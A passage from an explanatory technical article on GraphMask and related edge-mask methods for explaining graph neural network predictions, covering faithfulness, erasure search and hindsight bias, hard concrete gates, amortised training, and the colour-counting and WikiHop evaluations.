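# Edge-mask explanations for graph neural networks: GraphMask and related methods

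## What does it mean to ask which edges a graph neural network uses?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join some of them. For example, the nodes can be the atoms in a molecule, joined by chemical bonds, or the words in a parsed sentence, joined by grammatical relations. The network passes vectors of numbers along the edges and outputs a prediction about a node, a possible edge or the whole graph. Drug designers, fraud investigators and builders of recommender systems use these networks.

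A graph neural network's prediction alone does not show which edges it depended on. Edge-mask methods try to identify them by learning which of the vectors sent along a trained network's edges can be switched off without changing the output. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) presents one such method, GraphMask, developed for networks that process language. The question "which edges does the network use?" has several readings that give different answers even for a single node with three neighbours, so one has to settle which reading is meant before judging whether GraphMask or a related method gives the right answer.

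### Messages, layers and timesteps

Each node $v$ starts with a state $h_v^{(0)}$, a vector that describes it. A round of message passing then has two steps. For every edge from a node $u$ to a node $v$, the network computes a message from the states at both ends and from $r_{u,v}$, the type of relation between them:

$$m^{(k)}_{u,v} = M^{(k)}\big(h^{(k-1)}_u,\; h^{(k-1)}_v,\; r_{u,v}\big)$$

Node $v$ then combines the messages from all its neighbours, the set $\mathcal{N}(v)$, into a new state:

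$$h^{(k)}_v = A^{(k)}\big(\big\{\, m^{(k)}_{u,v} \;\big|\; u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \,\big\}\big)$$

The message function $M^{(k)}$ contains learned weights, and the aggregation function $A^{(k)}$ is typically a sum, mean or maximum. The superscript $k$ is the layer number, and each layer performs one round of message passing.

In many networks, each node sums its messages and then merges the sum with its own previous state, a step that the two equations leave out. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) described at least eight earlier models with this common scheme. For a prediction about the whole graph, a readout function then turns all the node states into one output. A node's own previous state does not travel along an edge in this scheme, so the node keeps that information even if an edge mask switches off every message.

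After one layer of the network, a node's state depends on its neighbours, after two on their neighbours as well, and after $L$ layers on everything up to $L$ edges away. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), which describes an earlier edge-mask method, calls this region the node's computation graph. It contains all the information the network uses for its prediction at that node, so an explanation of the prediction can ignore the rest of the graph.

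Each edge appears once in the input graph but carries a new message in every layer, so a graph with 100 directed edges gives rise to 300 messages in a three-layer network. Chemical bonds have no direction, and Gilmer and colleagues treat each one as two directed edges, so each bond carries two messages per layer. The messages on one edge can differ a good deal in content. In layer 1, the edge from $u$ to $v$ carries features of $u$ itself, while in layer 2 it carries what $u$ has just gathered from its own neighbours. A network might depend on only one of these messages. Deleting the edge from the input removes both, so it doesn't show which one the network depends on. GraphMask therefore assigns a separate gate to each edge in each layer.

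Layers are also different from timesteps. Gilmer and colleagues describe message passing as running for $T$ "time steps", but they mean layers. In forecasting and control, a timestep is one moment in a sequence of inputs or decisions. Suppose a three-layer network predicts traffic on a road map every five minutes. It runs all three layers on the readings from 9:00, then all three again on the readings from 9:05. With 100 edges, an hour of predictions takes 12 timesteps, 36 rounds of message passing and 3,600 messages.

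### What an explanation has to match

GraphMask's explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are computed for a trained network without changing its weights. The alternative is a self-interpretable network, in which one module picks out a subgraph, another predicts from that subgraph only, and the two are trained together. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that self-interpretable designs are often less accurate as a result, and that post-hoc methods may pick out features that are only spuriously correlated with the task.

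That risk concerns faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the network computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, because highlighted punctuation would reveal the errors, but the highlights would reflect nothing about how the classifier works. So neither users' approval of an explanation, such as a chemist agreeing with a highlighted ring of atoms, nor their improved performance is evidence that the explanation is faithful.

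Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the computation and loses information, so it will not match the computation on some inputs, and a critic can always find a counterexample. They ask for a graded measure that shows when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

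An edge mask expresses a claim about which edges the network uses by assigning a number to each edge. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the usual definitions. A hard mask assigns each edge either 0 or 1. A soft mask assigns any value from 0 to 1, and choosing a threshold $t$ turns it into a hard one. The complement of a hard mask swaps the zeros and ones, so it keeps exactly the edges the original dropped.

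Dropping an edge can mean multiplying its message by 0 or deleting the message. These have the same effect if nodes add up their messages, but if nodes take the mean, deletion also changes the number they divide by. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that a network trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when most of those neighbours are removed, so GraphMask replaces each dropped message with a learned baseline vector.

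### A node with three incoming messages

Suppose a node in a one-layer network receives three messages, the numbers 2, −2 and 1. The node adds them up and outputs "yes" if the sum is greater than 0 and "no" otherwise. Here the sum is 1, so the output is "yes". Three messages have eight possible hard masks, few enough to try them all.

| Messages kept | Messages dropped | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
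| 2, −2, 1 | none | 1 | yes |
| 2, 1 | −2 | 3 | yes |
| −2, 1 | 2 | −1 | no |
| 2, −2 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | −2, 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 2, −2 | 1 | yes |
| −2 | 2, 1 | −2 | no |
| none | 2, −2, 1 | 0 | no |

One reading of "the edges that matter" is the necessary edges, those whose removal changes the output. Dropping either 2 or 1 alone flips the answer, but dropping −2 alone does not, so by this test only the edges carrying 2 and 1 matter. However, if 2 and −2 are dropped together, the sum is unchanged and the answer is still "yes". Whether the message 2 is necessary therefore depends on whether −2 is still there, so calling a single edge superfluous is not very informative without specifying what happens to the other edges. Ying and colleagues point to a similar dependence in real tasks, where an edge matters only if another path in the graph closes a cycle with it.

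Another reading is that the edges a network uses form a sufficient set, meaning one whose messages produce the same output on their own. The whole graph is always sufficient but useless as an explanation, so we look for a minimal set, from which no edge can be removed without changing the output. The table has two such sets, message 2 alone and message 1 alone, and they have no edge in common. A method that returns either is correct by this standard, but a reader who sees only one would have no reason to suspect that the other exists.

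One may instead want all the edges the network used. The node added three numbers, including −2. The edge that carried −2 is in neither minimal sufficient set and fails the necessity test, but predicting the node's behavior requires knowing about it, because the output would have been "no" if its message had been −4.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, proposed asking for necessity and sufficiency at once. Leaving out node features, let $A$ be the matrix that records which edges the graph has, $M$ a hard mask over it, $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry, and $\hat{y}$ the network's original prediction. Keeping only the masked-in edges must preserve the prediction, and removing exactly those edges must change it:

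$$\arg\max_c P(c \mid A \odot M) = \hat{y}, \qquad \arg\max_c P(c \mid A - A \odot M) \neq \hat{y}$$

Their example is a molecule that a network classifies as mutagenic because it contains nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with a nitro group attached. A search for sufficient edges finds the nitrobenzene along with stray edges from other carbon rings. A search for necessary edges finds only three edges. Removing them breaks the structure, but they are too few to show what it is. A search for edges that are both sufficient and necessary recovers the whole nitrobenzene.

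It is a real improvement for the molecule, but it does not make the answer unique in general. In the table, every mask with the output "yes" passes both tests: the 2 alone, the 1 alone, the two together, and the full graph. Preferring the smallest mask still leaves a tie between the 2 alone and the 1 alone. Requiring the mask to reproduce the sum of 1 as well as the answer would break the tie in favor of the 1, but that explanation still leaves out the two messages that cancelled.

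Soft masks can also introduce new values. If the message with value 2 gets a weight of 0.4 and the others get 0, the sum is 0.8 and the output is "yes", so the mask seems to work. But the original network had no message of 0.8, and converting the mask to a hard one with a threshold of 0.5 removes every message and changes the output to "no". *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, calls this the "introduced evidence" problem and notes that hard masks do not have it.

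Surveys make the same distinction between factual methods, which look for the part of the input behind the prediction, and counterfactual methods, which look for the smallest change that would alter it. *ATEX-CF* (2026) keeps this distinction and reports that counterfactual methods still mostly delete edges, though some newer ones also add them. An edge mask can only delete edges, so a mask over a molecule's existing bonds cannot show that a prediction depends on a bond the molecule lacks.

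### Erasure search

The most direct way to find a small sufficient set of edges is to search for the largest set that one can remove without changing the output. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this erasure search and treat it as the ideal that GraphMask should approximate with less computation. Erasure search guarantees that the network can produce the same output without the information the removed edges carried, whereas scores from gradients or attention weights do not.

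The idea goes back to work on text that searched for necessary inputs rather than sufficient ones. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) looked for the smallest set of words whose removal flips a classifier's decision. For the three-message node, the two searches happen to pick the same edges, because removing either the 2 or the 1 flips the answer and keeping either preserves it. With two messages of 1 and the same rule, the searches differ, because either message is sufficient but both must be removed to flip the output.

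Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, instead removed the least important words for as long as the prediction held. One reading-comprehension model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph. When the question was reduced to "did", the model gave the same answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People's scores on this dataset fell from about 81 to 32 when they were shown reduced questions instead of the originals. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to the model's overconfidence on inputs unlike its training data. That seems right, but the result also weakens the case for using erasure to explain predictions. The word "did" is sufficient for the prediction, yet it would be odd to conclude that the model had answered the full question by reading that word. Their search also often returned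 several reduced versions of equal length. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) likewise separates genuine minimal sufficient sets from ones that appear only as artefacts of removing features.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a graph task to expose the same weakness. A network must decide whether a node has more edges of one colour than of another, so it has to count every edge of both colours. When the first colour has more edges, a single edge of that colour is enough to reproduce the answer, and erasure search keeps that edge and discards the rest. They call this error hindsight bias. Because the search starts from the known output, it finds a few edges that reproduce that output rather than all the edges the network used to compute it.

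Even if sufficient sets are acceptable explanations, an exact search for them is rarely feasible. Each of $n$ edges can be kept or removed, so there are $2^n$ subsets, which is 8 for three edges, about a million for 20, and about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ for 100. At a billion runs of the network per second, testing every subset of 100 edges would take about 40 trillion years. If the search chooses edges separately for each layer, $L$ layers give $2^{nL}$ subsets. The question-answering network that Schlichtkrull and colleagues analysed has thousands of edges per example.

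The search also cannot safely skip the subsets of a set that has already failed. Keeping −2 and 1 gives "no", but keeping 1 alone gives "yes". This is possible because messages in a neural network can cancel each other.

Practical methods therefore take shortcuts. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) repeatedly remove the feature whose removal reduces the output least, then build the smallest sufficient set from the features removed last. They exclude that set and repeat the procedure on the remaining features until those no longer support the decision. Finding $k$ such sets among $p$ features takes on the order of $p^2k$ model runs, or around a million runs per set for a thousand edges. On the three-message node, the procedure removes −2, then 1, and returns the message 2. The remaining messages, −2 and 1, have a negative sum, so the procedure stops without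 finding that 1 alone would have been enough.

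## How does GraphMask decide which messages can be dropped?

GraphMask uses a small neural network, the gate network, to decide whether to keep or drop each message, instead of searching over subsets of edges. The gate network bases each decision on a few vectors that the original network has already computed. Schlichtkrull and colleagues train it once on many graphs and then apply it to graphs it has never processed. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) presents DiffMask, a related method for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. DiffMask has the same objective, the same type of gate and the same learned replacement for whatever a gate drops.

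### Two runs of the network

To explain a prediction, GraphMask runs the trained network twice on the same graph. The first run is the ordinary one, and it yields every node state $h$ and every message $m$. The gate network $g$, with learned weights $\pi$, then computes a gate for each edge $(u,v)$ in each layer $k$:

$$z^{(k)}_{u,v} = g_\pi\big(h^{(k-1)}_u,\; h^{(k-1)}_v,\; m^{(k)}_{u,v}\big)$$

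A gate of 1 keeps the message and a gate of 0 drops it. In the second run, each message passes through its gate, and a baseline vector $b^{(k)}$ takes the place of a dropped message:

$$\tilde m^{(k)}_{u,v} = z^{(k)}_{u,v}\, m^{(k)}_{u,v} + \big(1 - z^{(k)}_{u,v}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

The nodes aggregate these masked messages into new states, from which the next layer computes its messages. A message with an open gate in layer 2 can therefore differ from the same message in the first run. Suppose $u$ sends a message to $v$ in layer 1, and $v$ sends one to $w$ in layer 2. If the gate on the first message is closed, the second message no longer contains any information that $v$ received from $u$, even if its own gate is open. Information can travel from $u$ to $w$ along this path only if both gates are open, so a hard mask for each layer lets a reader trace paths through the graph. Schlichtkrull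 and colleagues wanted this because they consider paths one of the most natural ways to present a graph network's reasoning.

If the second run gives the same prediction as the first, the model did not need the messages whose gates were closed for that graph. One can check every explanation this way. GraphMask learns only the weights $\pi$ and one baseline vector per layer.

Inside the gate network, the two node states and the message form one long vector $q^{(k)}_{u,v}$, and a network with one hidden layer turns it into a single number:

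$$\gamma^{(k)}_{u,v} = W^{(k)}_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{LN}(W^{(k)}_1 q^{(k)}_{u,v})\big)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weight matrices, LN (layer normalization) rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The number $\gamma$ is the gate's location, and a higher value makes the gate more likely to be open. The type of relation between the two nodes affects the message but is not a separate input.

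### Replacing a message instead of deleting it

If each node in a network sums the messages from about 40 neighbours, and each message is a number near 3, then the network's later weights have only processed sums near 120. Deleting 38 of the messages leaves a sum of about 6, and the output may change simply because 6 is so far outside the usual range, even if the content of those messages didn't matter. Replacing each dropped message with a baseline of 3 keeps the sum near 120, within the usual range.

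Multiplying a dropped message by zero has a related problem. De Cao and colleagues point out that it assumes the zero vector carries no information, a strong assumption about a trained network's representations. Replacing the message with a learned vector avoids having to guess which value is neutral.

GraphMask replaces each dropped message with a baseline vector shared by all edges in the layer, so the replacement carries nothing specific to that message. It does preserve the number of neighbours, because a node that sums 38 copies of the baseline gets a different total from one that sums five. GraphMask can therefore mark an edge as superfluous even when the network needs the edge to be there, for example to count neighbours, if the content of its message does not matter.

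A learned baseline can also supply the answer by itself. Take the earlier node with the messages 2, −2 and 1, whose sum of 1 gives "yes". With a baseline of 1/3, closing all three gates gives $3 \times 1/3 = 1$, so the sum and the output are unchanged, and the mask wrongly suggests that the node needed none of its messages. De Cao and colleagues found this problem when they fitted DiffMask to one example at a time. The method learned a baseline for that example and masked every hidden state in every layer. A single vector cannot supply the right answer for many examples with different answers, so GraphMask learns its baselines from the whole training set, together with the gate network.

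### The objective and its tolerance

GraphMask's training objective is to close as many gates as possible while the output stays nearly the same. The output cannot stay exactly the same, because even a tiny change to the messages will usually shift the output slightly. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore choose a divergence $D$, a number that measures how far apart two outputs are, and a tolerance $\beta$. Let $f(\mathcal G, \mathcal X)$ be the original output for a graph $\mathcal G$ with input vectors $\mathcal X$, and $f(\mathcal G_S, \mathcal X)$ the output with masked messages. For each graph, the problem is

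$$\min_{\pi,\,b}\; \sum_{k}\sum_{(u,v)} \mathbf 1\big[z^{(k)}_{u,v} \neq 0\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big[f(\mathcal G,\mathcal X)\,\|\,f(\mathcal G_S,\mathcal X)\big] \le \beta$$

The double sum counts the open gates, meaning those with nonzero values. This count is called the $L_0$ norm. Summing the gate values instead would give the wrong penalty, because a hundred gates at 0.1 would have the same total as ten gates at 1, even though all hundred still let something through.

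Ordinary gradient descent has no way to enforce a constraint, so the method moves it into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \geq 0$, an adjustable weight on the violation:

$$\max_{\lambda}\,\min_{\pi,\,b} \sum_{(\mathcal G,\mathcal X)} \Big( \sum_{k}\sum_{(u,v)} \mathbf 1\big[z^{(k)}_{u,v} \neq 0\big] + \lambda\big(D[f(\mathcal G,\mathcal X)\,\|\,f(\mathcal G_S,\mathcal X)] - \beta\big)\Big)$$

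Training adjusts the gates and baselines to lower this quantity, and adjusts $\lambda$ to raise it. If the divergence is 0.05 and the tolerance is 0.03, the bracket after $\lambda$ is positive, so $\lambda$ grows and training puts more weight on reproducing the output. Once the divergence falls to 0.01, $\lambda$ shrinks and training puts more weight on closing gates again. The user therefore sets how much the output may change, and doesn't have to decide how much divergence to accept for each closed gate.

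Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that a tolerance of 0.03 performed well on all their tasks. How far this lets a prediction move depends on the choice of divergence $D$. Suppose $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which De Cao and colleagues used for DiffMask. If the original network gives "yes" a probability of 0.90, a tolerance of 0.03 lets the masked network lower it to about 0.81. But if the original probability is 0.55, the masked network can lower it to 0.45, which changes the answer to "no" with a divergence of only 0.02. De Cao and colleagues set much looser limits, 0.5 for sentiment classification and 1 for question answering. With a limit of 0.5, even a probability of 0.90 could fall to about 0.43, which would also change the answer.

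The tolerance also does not limit the divergence for each individual graph. One $\lambda$ multiplies the sum over all training graphs, so the objective controls the average divergence, and a graph at 0.01 can offset another at 0.05. The objective does not constrain graphs outside the training set. Anyone who relies on a particular mask should therefore compare the outputs of the two runs for that graph.

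### Gates that can reach exactly zero

The objective has no useful gradient because each gate can only be 0 or 1, so a small change in the gate network's weights usually leaves the gates, and therefore the number of open gates, unchanged. REINFORCE addresses this by sampling hard gates at random and making the successful samples more likely, but its gradient estimates are noisy. Straight-through estimators keep the hard gates but substitute the gradient of a smoother function, which introduces bias.

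Schlichtkrull and colleagues instead sample each gate from the hard concrete distribution. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, introduced this distribution to remove weights from a network during training. It gives values between 0 and 1, but has a substantial chance of giving exactly 0 or exactly 1. Sampling starts with a random number $u$, spread evenly between 0 and 1:

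$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \gamma}{\tau}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1,\; \max(0,\; s(r-l)+l)\big)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ keeps $s$ strictly between 0 and 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly $s$ clusters near 0 and 1. The next step stretches the range of $s$ so that it runs from a lower limit $l$ below 0 to an upper limit $r$ above 1. Finally, the minimum and maximum clip values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1.

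The published GraphMask formula appears to have a misprint at the stretching step. Schlichtkrull and colleagues, and De Cao and colleagues, both print $s(l-r)+r$, with the two limits swapped. As $s$ rises from 0 to 1, this expression falls from $r$ to $l$, so a high location would close gates. Both papers describe the opposite in their text, with positive locations pushing gates towards 1. Louizos and colleagues give the order used above, as does *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which restates the distribution. Anyone who implemented the printed version with the settings below would start training with about 80% of the gates shut.

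The GraphMask paper gives the temperature as 1/3 but no values for the limits. The implementation in PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph neural networks, uses that temperature with limits of −0.2 and 1.2 (*Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer*). With these settings and a gate location of 2, a draw of $u = 0.5$ gives $s = 0.998$, which is stretched to 1.197 and clipped to exactly 1. A draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $s = 0.356$ and a partly open gate of 0.30. A draw of $u = 0.05$ gives $s = 0.056$, which is stretched to −0.12 and clipped to exactly 0.

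The chance that a gate is not zero has a simple formula, which Louizos and colleagues derive from the distribution:

$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\gamma - \tau \log\frac{-l}{r}\right) = \sigma(\gamma + 0.597)$$

The value 0.597 is $\tfrac13 \log 6$, where 6 is the ratio of 1.2 to 0.2. The table shows how the outcomes change with the location.

| Location | Exactly 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Exactly 1 | Not zero |
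|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9% | 12.8% | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| 0 | 35.5% | 29.0% | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| −3 | 91.7% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 8.3% |

The sum of these chances over all edges and layers is the expected number of open gates. With 300 messages, this is about 279 if every gate is at location 2 and about 25 if every gate is at −3. The expected number changes smoothly with the locations, so it can replace the raw count in the objective. The divergence term also has a gradient, because the randomness comes only from $u$, and for a fixed $u$ we can calculate how the gate changes with its location.

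The chance that a gate at a given location is non-zero depends on the chosen limits and temperature. Louizos and colleagues used limits of −0.1 and 1.1 with a temperature of 2/3, which are also the defaults for *BinaryConcreteStochasticGates* in the Captum library. With those values, a gate at location −3 has a 20% chance of being non-zero, compared with the 8% given above. DiffMask uses limits of −0.2 and 1.0 with a temperature of 0.2. Its gates never reach exactly 1, which De Cao and colleagues consider harmless because only the distinction between zero and non-zero matters.

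Only a gate of exactly zero guarantees that none of a message gets through, because later layers could in principle amplify even a message multiplied by 0.001. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore score each message by the probability that its gate is non-zero, rather than by the gate's average value. In their experiments, the scores ended up close to 0 or 1, so the masks were nearly hard.

De Cao and colleagues compared hard concrete gates with REINFORCE on a small sentiment classifier. They fitted masks separately to each sentence and used sentences of up to 25 words, short enough for an exact erasure search to find the best possible masks. Hard concrete gates reached an optimal mask for 33% of the sentences and REINFORCE for 9%. This supports the choice of the hard concrete distribution, although it still missed the optimum for two thirds of these short sentences.

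### Training the gates

Training begins with the gates open, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe as essential for learning. They add a bias of 2 to every location, so a gate network that initially outputs numbers near 0 gives each gate a 93% chance of being non-zero. The network has to learn to output −5 to lower that chance to 8%. De Cao and colleagues use a bias of 5, which gives a chance above 99% with their settings. They explain that an untrained gate network has no basis for masking anything.

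The shape of the distribution suggests another reason. When a sampled gate is exactly 0 or 1, a slight change in its location leaves it there, so the divergence term gives that gate no gradient. At location −3, only 5.6% of samples fall between 0 and 1. A gate that starts shut would therefore rarely get a gradient that could open it, while the term that counts open gates would keep lowering its location. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that clipping makes the gradients sparse but don't expect this to be a problem, since many common networks also have sparse gradients.

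Schlichtkrull and colleagues add the gates in stages. They train gates on the top layer for a set number of iterations, then add gates to the layer below and train both sets, and so on down to the bottom. One iteration per stage worked best for their language-parsing task, and three for question answering. They report that this order helped but do not explain why. A plausible reason is that it starts with the smallest disturbance, since masking the top layer affects only the last round of message passing, while masking the bottom layer alters every state and message above it.

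The multiplier $\lambda$, which weights the divergence, needs its own optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into updates. GraphMask uses a learning rate of 0.01 for $\lambda$, a hundred times the 0.0001 for the gates and baselines, so $\lambda$ can change quickly when the gates begin to damage the output.

Each training iteration runs the original network forward to compute the gates, then does the masked run and computes its gradients. According to Schlichtkrull and colleagues, this takes at most twice the computation of an ordinary iteration with the original network, and they ran every experiment on a single graphics card. After training, explaining a new graph takes one original run, the gate computations and one masked run, however many edges the graph has.

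The gate network as described needs each message as a separate vector, but some graph networks never compute messages individually. They multiply a matrix of all node states by a matrix that records the edges, which handles all the messages at once. Computing gates for these networks in the ordinary way would mean forming a message for every possible pair of nodes. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges, that would be a million messages instead of 5,000.

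For such networks, Schlichtkrull and colleagues use a matrix form of the gate that takes less computation. It transforms each node's state once, then computes the location for a pair of nodes by multiplying the transformed state of one by the untransformed state of the other. The result still has an entry for each pair, but each entry takes one product of two vectors instead of a pass through the gate network. This gate doesn't take the message as an input, though separate weights for each relation type recover some of the information the message would have provided. The researchers used this form for question answering and the ordinary one for the parsing task.

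### What a gate's decision can depend on

GraphMask is amortised, meaning that one gate network, trained on many examples, produces the masks for all of them. The alternative is to give every gate in every example its own location parameter and adjust these parameters directly until the mask reproduces the known output. This resembles erasure search and has the same weakness, hindsight bias.

Amortisation changes which messages can be dropped at the node that receives 2, −2 and 1. A search fitted to this one case can keep only the 2. In GraphMask, the gate on the −2 depends only on that message and the states of the two nodes it connects, which may not indicate that a 2 on another edge will cancel it. If the gate network learned to drop −2 here, it would also drop it when the other messages were 1 and 0.5, which would change the answer from "no" to "yes". Such errors raise the average divergence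 during training, so the gate network learns to keep −2. It can learn to drop a message of 0.01, which seldom affects the answer whatever the other messages are.

This protection, however, depends on the training graphs. If the messages 2 and −2 always arrived together, a gate network could drop both without penalty. The mask would then be right for that dataset but could be wrong for a graph where they arrived separately.

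With amortisation, a gate's inputs must not include anything the original network computes after the message. The final output affects training through the divergence, but it is never an input to a gate. Schlichtkrull and colleagues contrast this with the Readout Bottleneck, a method that Schulz and colleagues developed for image networks, in which a trained mask network also takes inputs from later layers. Those layers contain information about the final answer, so the mask network can select whatever supports it.

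The appendix to the GraphMask paper is slightly inconsistent with the main equation on this point. It labels the gate's input states $h^{(k)}$, which, read literally, would include the state that node $v$ computes after the message arrives. The main equation uses $h^{(k-1)}$, which fits the rule.

DiffMask applies the same rule to a different question, namely how early a transformer's hidden states contain enough information to discard an input word. Each layer casts a vote $v_i^{(k)}$ on word $i$, and the mask at depth $\ell$ is the product of the votes so far:

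$$z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}$$

A single vote of 0 drops the word. De Cao and colleagues applied this to a 24-layer version of the language model BERT. The model had to answer "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" from a passage that mentioned both Stanford University and the Santa Clara Marriott. The hidden states did not contain enough information to discard the hotel until somewhere between layers 13 and 16.

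The result also suggests that GraphMask's rule against looking ahead restricts low layers more than high ones. A gate in the first layer can use only the initial node states and one message. In the last layer of a deep network, the node states may already contain most of the information that determines the answer, and a gate there could use it without breaking the rule.

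## What evidence shows that GraphMask's masks match what a model does?

A mask that preserves a network's output keeps a sufficient set of messages, but the network may have used others too. Testing whether a mask shows exactly what the network used requires a network whose use of its edges is already known. Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained such a network on the colour-counting task mentioned earlier. They then applied GraphMask to two language-processing networks, where the evidence is more indirect because nobody knows which edges those networks use.

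### Counting colours on a star

Each graph in the counting task is a star, with a centre node, 6 to 12 outer nodes and an edge from each outer node to the centre. Every edge has a colour, and the query is a pair of colours to compare. The model has a single layer, which computes a message for each edge from the edge's colour and the query. The centre adds up the messages, and a small network with one hidden layer turns the sum into an answer. After training, the model answered every example correctly.

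Because of that perfect score, Schlichtkrull and colleagues could say that a correct mask keeps every edge of the two queried colours and drops the rest. A network that ignored some of those edges would make mistakes when the two counts were close, and the other colours don't affect the answer.

They compared the masks from six methods with this answer key. GNNExplainer fits a soft mask to one example at a time. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients of the output as each message grows from zero to full strength. The information bottleneck, adapted from the work of Schulz and colleagues on images, mixes random noise into the messages. These three methods give graded scores, which the researchers turned into hard masks using whichever threshold worked best on validation examples. In the table, precision is the percentage of kept edges that belong in the correct mask, recall is the percentage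 of the correct mask's edges that the method kept, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, amortised | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

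The methods in the top three rows have very high precision and very low recall. They rarely kept an irrelevant edge, but they missed most of the relevant ones.

### How one edge can reproduce the answer

Take a star with three black edges, two blue and two red, and ask whether it has more black edges than blue. If dropped edges count for nothing, these are some of the possible masks:

| Edges kept | Black | Blue | Answer |
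|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3 | 2 | yes |
| All black and blue edges | 3 | 2 | yes |
| One black edge | 1 | 0 | yes |
| One blue edge | 0 | 1 | no |
| None | 0 | 0 | no |

When a star has more black edges than blue, erasure search keeps only one black edge. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 20%, and its F1 score is 33%. For a star with two black edges and three blue, the correct answer is "no", and the search keeps no edges, because zero black edges do not outnumber zero blue ones. It also gives the same explanation for three black edges against two blue as for nine against none, although the first star is one edge away from a tie.

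This is the hindsight bias described earlier, because the search can discard two black edges and both blue ones only by starting from the answer. A more thorough search does not help. De Cao and colleagues got pathological masks even from an exact search in their work on DiffMask, so the problem is the objective.

Amortisation prevents this shortcut, as it did for the node with three messages. If the gate network dropped blue edges for this query, it would give the wrong answer for a star with three black edges and four blue ones, whereas dropping red edges would not change the answer. The mask that keeps the fewest edges and still works across all the stars is therefore the correct one, and amortised GraphMask came very close to it.

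Amortisation alone can't explain GraphMask's score of 99.4. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also gave their version of the information bottleneck a single trained gate network, with the same inputs as GraphMask's and no access to later layers, but it scored only 52.6. This version differs from GraphMask in its soft gates, noise and training penalty, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

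Integrated gradients did much better, and its remaining errors seem to come from differences in the scale of its scores. The scores varied greatly between stars with different numbers of edges, so no single threshold separated relevant from irrelevant edges in every star. A separate threshold for each star might have prevented some of these errors.

### How much the star test can establish

The test suits amortised GraphMask unusually well. Every node in a star starts with the same state, which encodes only the query, and each message depends only on that state and the edge's colour. Two black edges in one star therefore give the gate network identical inputs and receive the same gate location. Apart from random sampling, GraphMask has to keep or drop all the black edges together, so it could not learn erasure search's one-edge mask even if the training objective favoured it. The correct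 mask also keeps or drops all edges of the same colour together. The experiment is good evidence that amortisation prevents hindsight bias on this task, but a weak test of whether the gates can identify the right edges when every edge is different.

The answer key also assumes that an explanation should contain all the edges that the network used. Erasure search made no mistakes if an explanation should instead be a minimal set of edges that is sufficient for the same answer. Its F1 of 28.6 reflects the difference between these two definitions, and someone who wants to know the least evidence that would give the same answer might reasonably prefer its mask.

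A more general problem with answer keys is that they describe the task, while the network may have solved it in some other way. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, notes that it is not always clear whether a model used the supposed ground truth in its decision. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021) cites a similar warning from Faber and colleagues. On the star task, a network could in principle count the blue edges by subtracting every other colour from the total, so its answer would also depend on the red edges. GraphMask's close agreement with the key makes this unlikely, but that argument is circular because it relies on the method being tested to validate the key. A more direct check would be to add or remove single edges in stars that are close to a tie and record whether the network's answer changes.

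### A question-answering network

The first real network answers questions from WikiHop, a dataset in which each question comes with an average of about 14 documents and 20 candidate answers. De Cao, Aziz and Titov, two of whom also co-wrote the GraphMask paper, built the network in 2019. Each node is a mention of an entity in the question or the documents. Edges join mentions with the same name, mentions in the same document, and mentions that coreference software has identified as referring to the same thing. A fourth type, the complement edge, joins every pair that has no other link. The network has three layers of message passing.

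GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 58.6%. The table shows the percentage of all retained messages that belongs to each type and layer.

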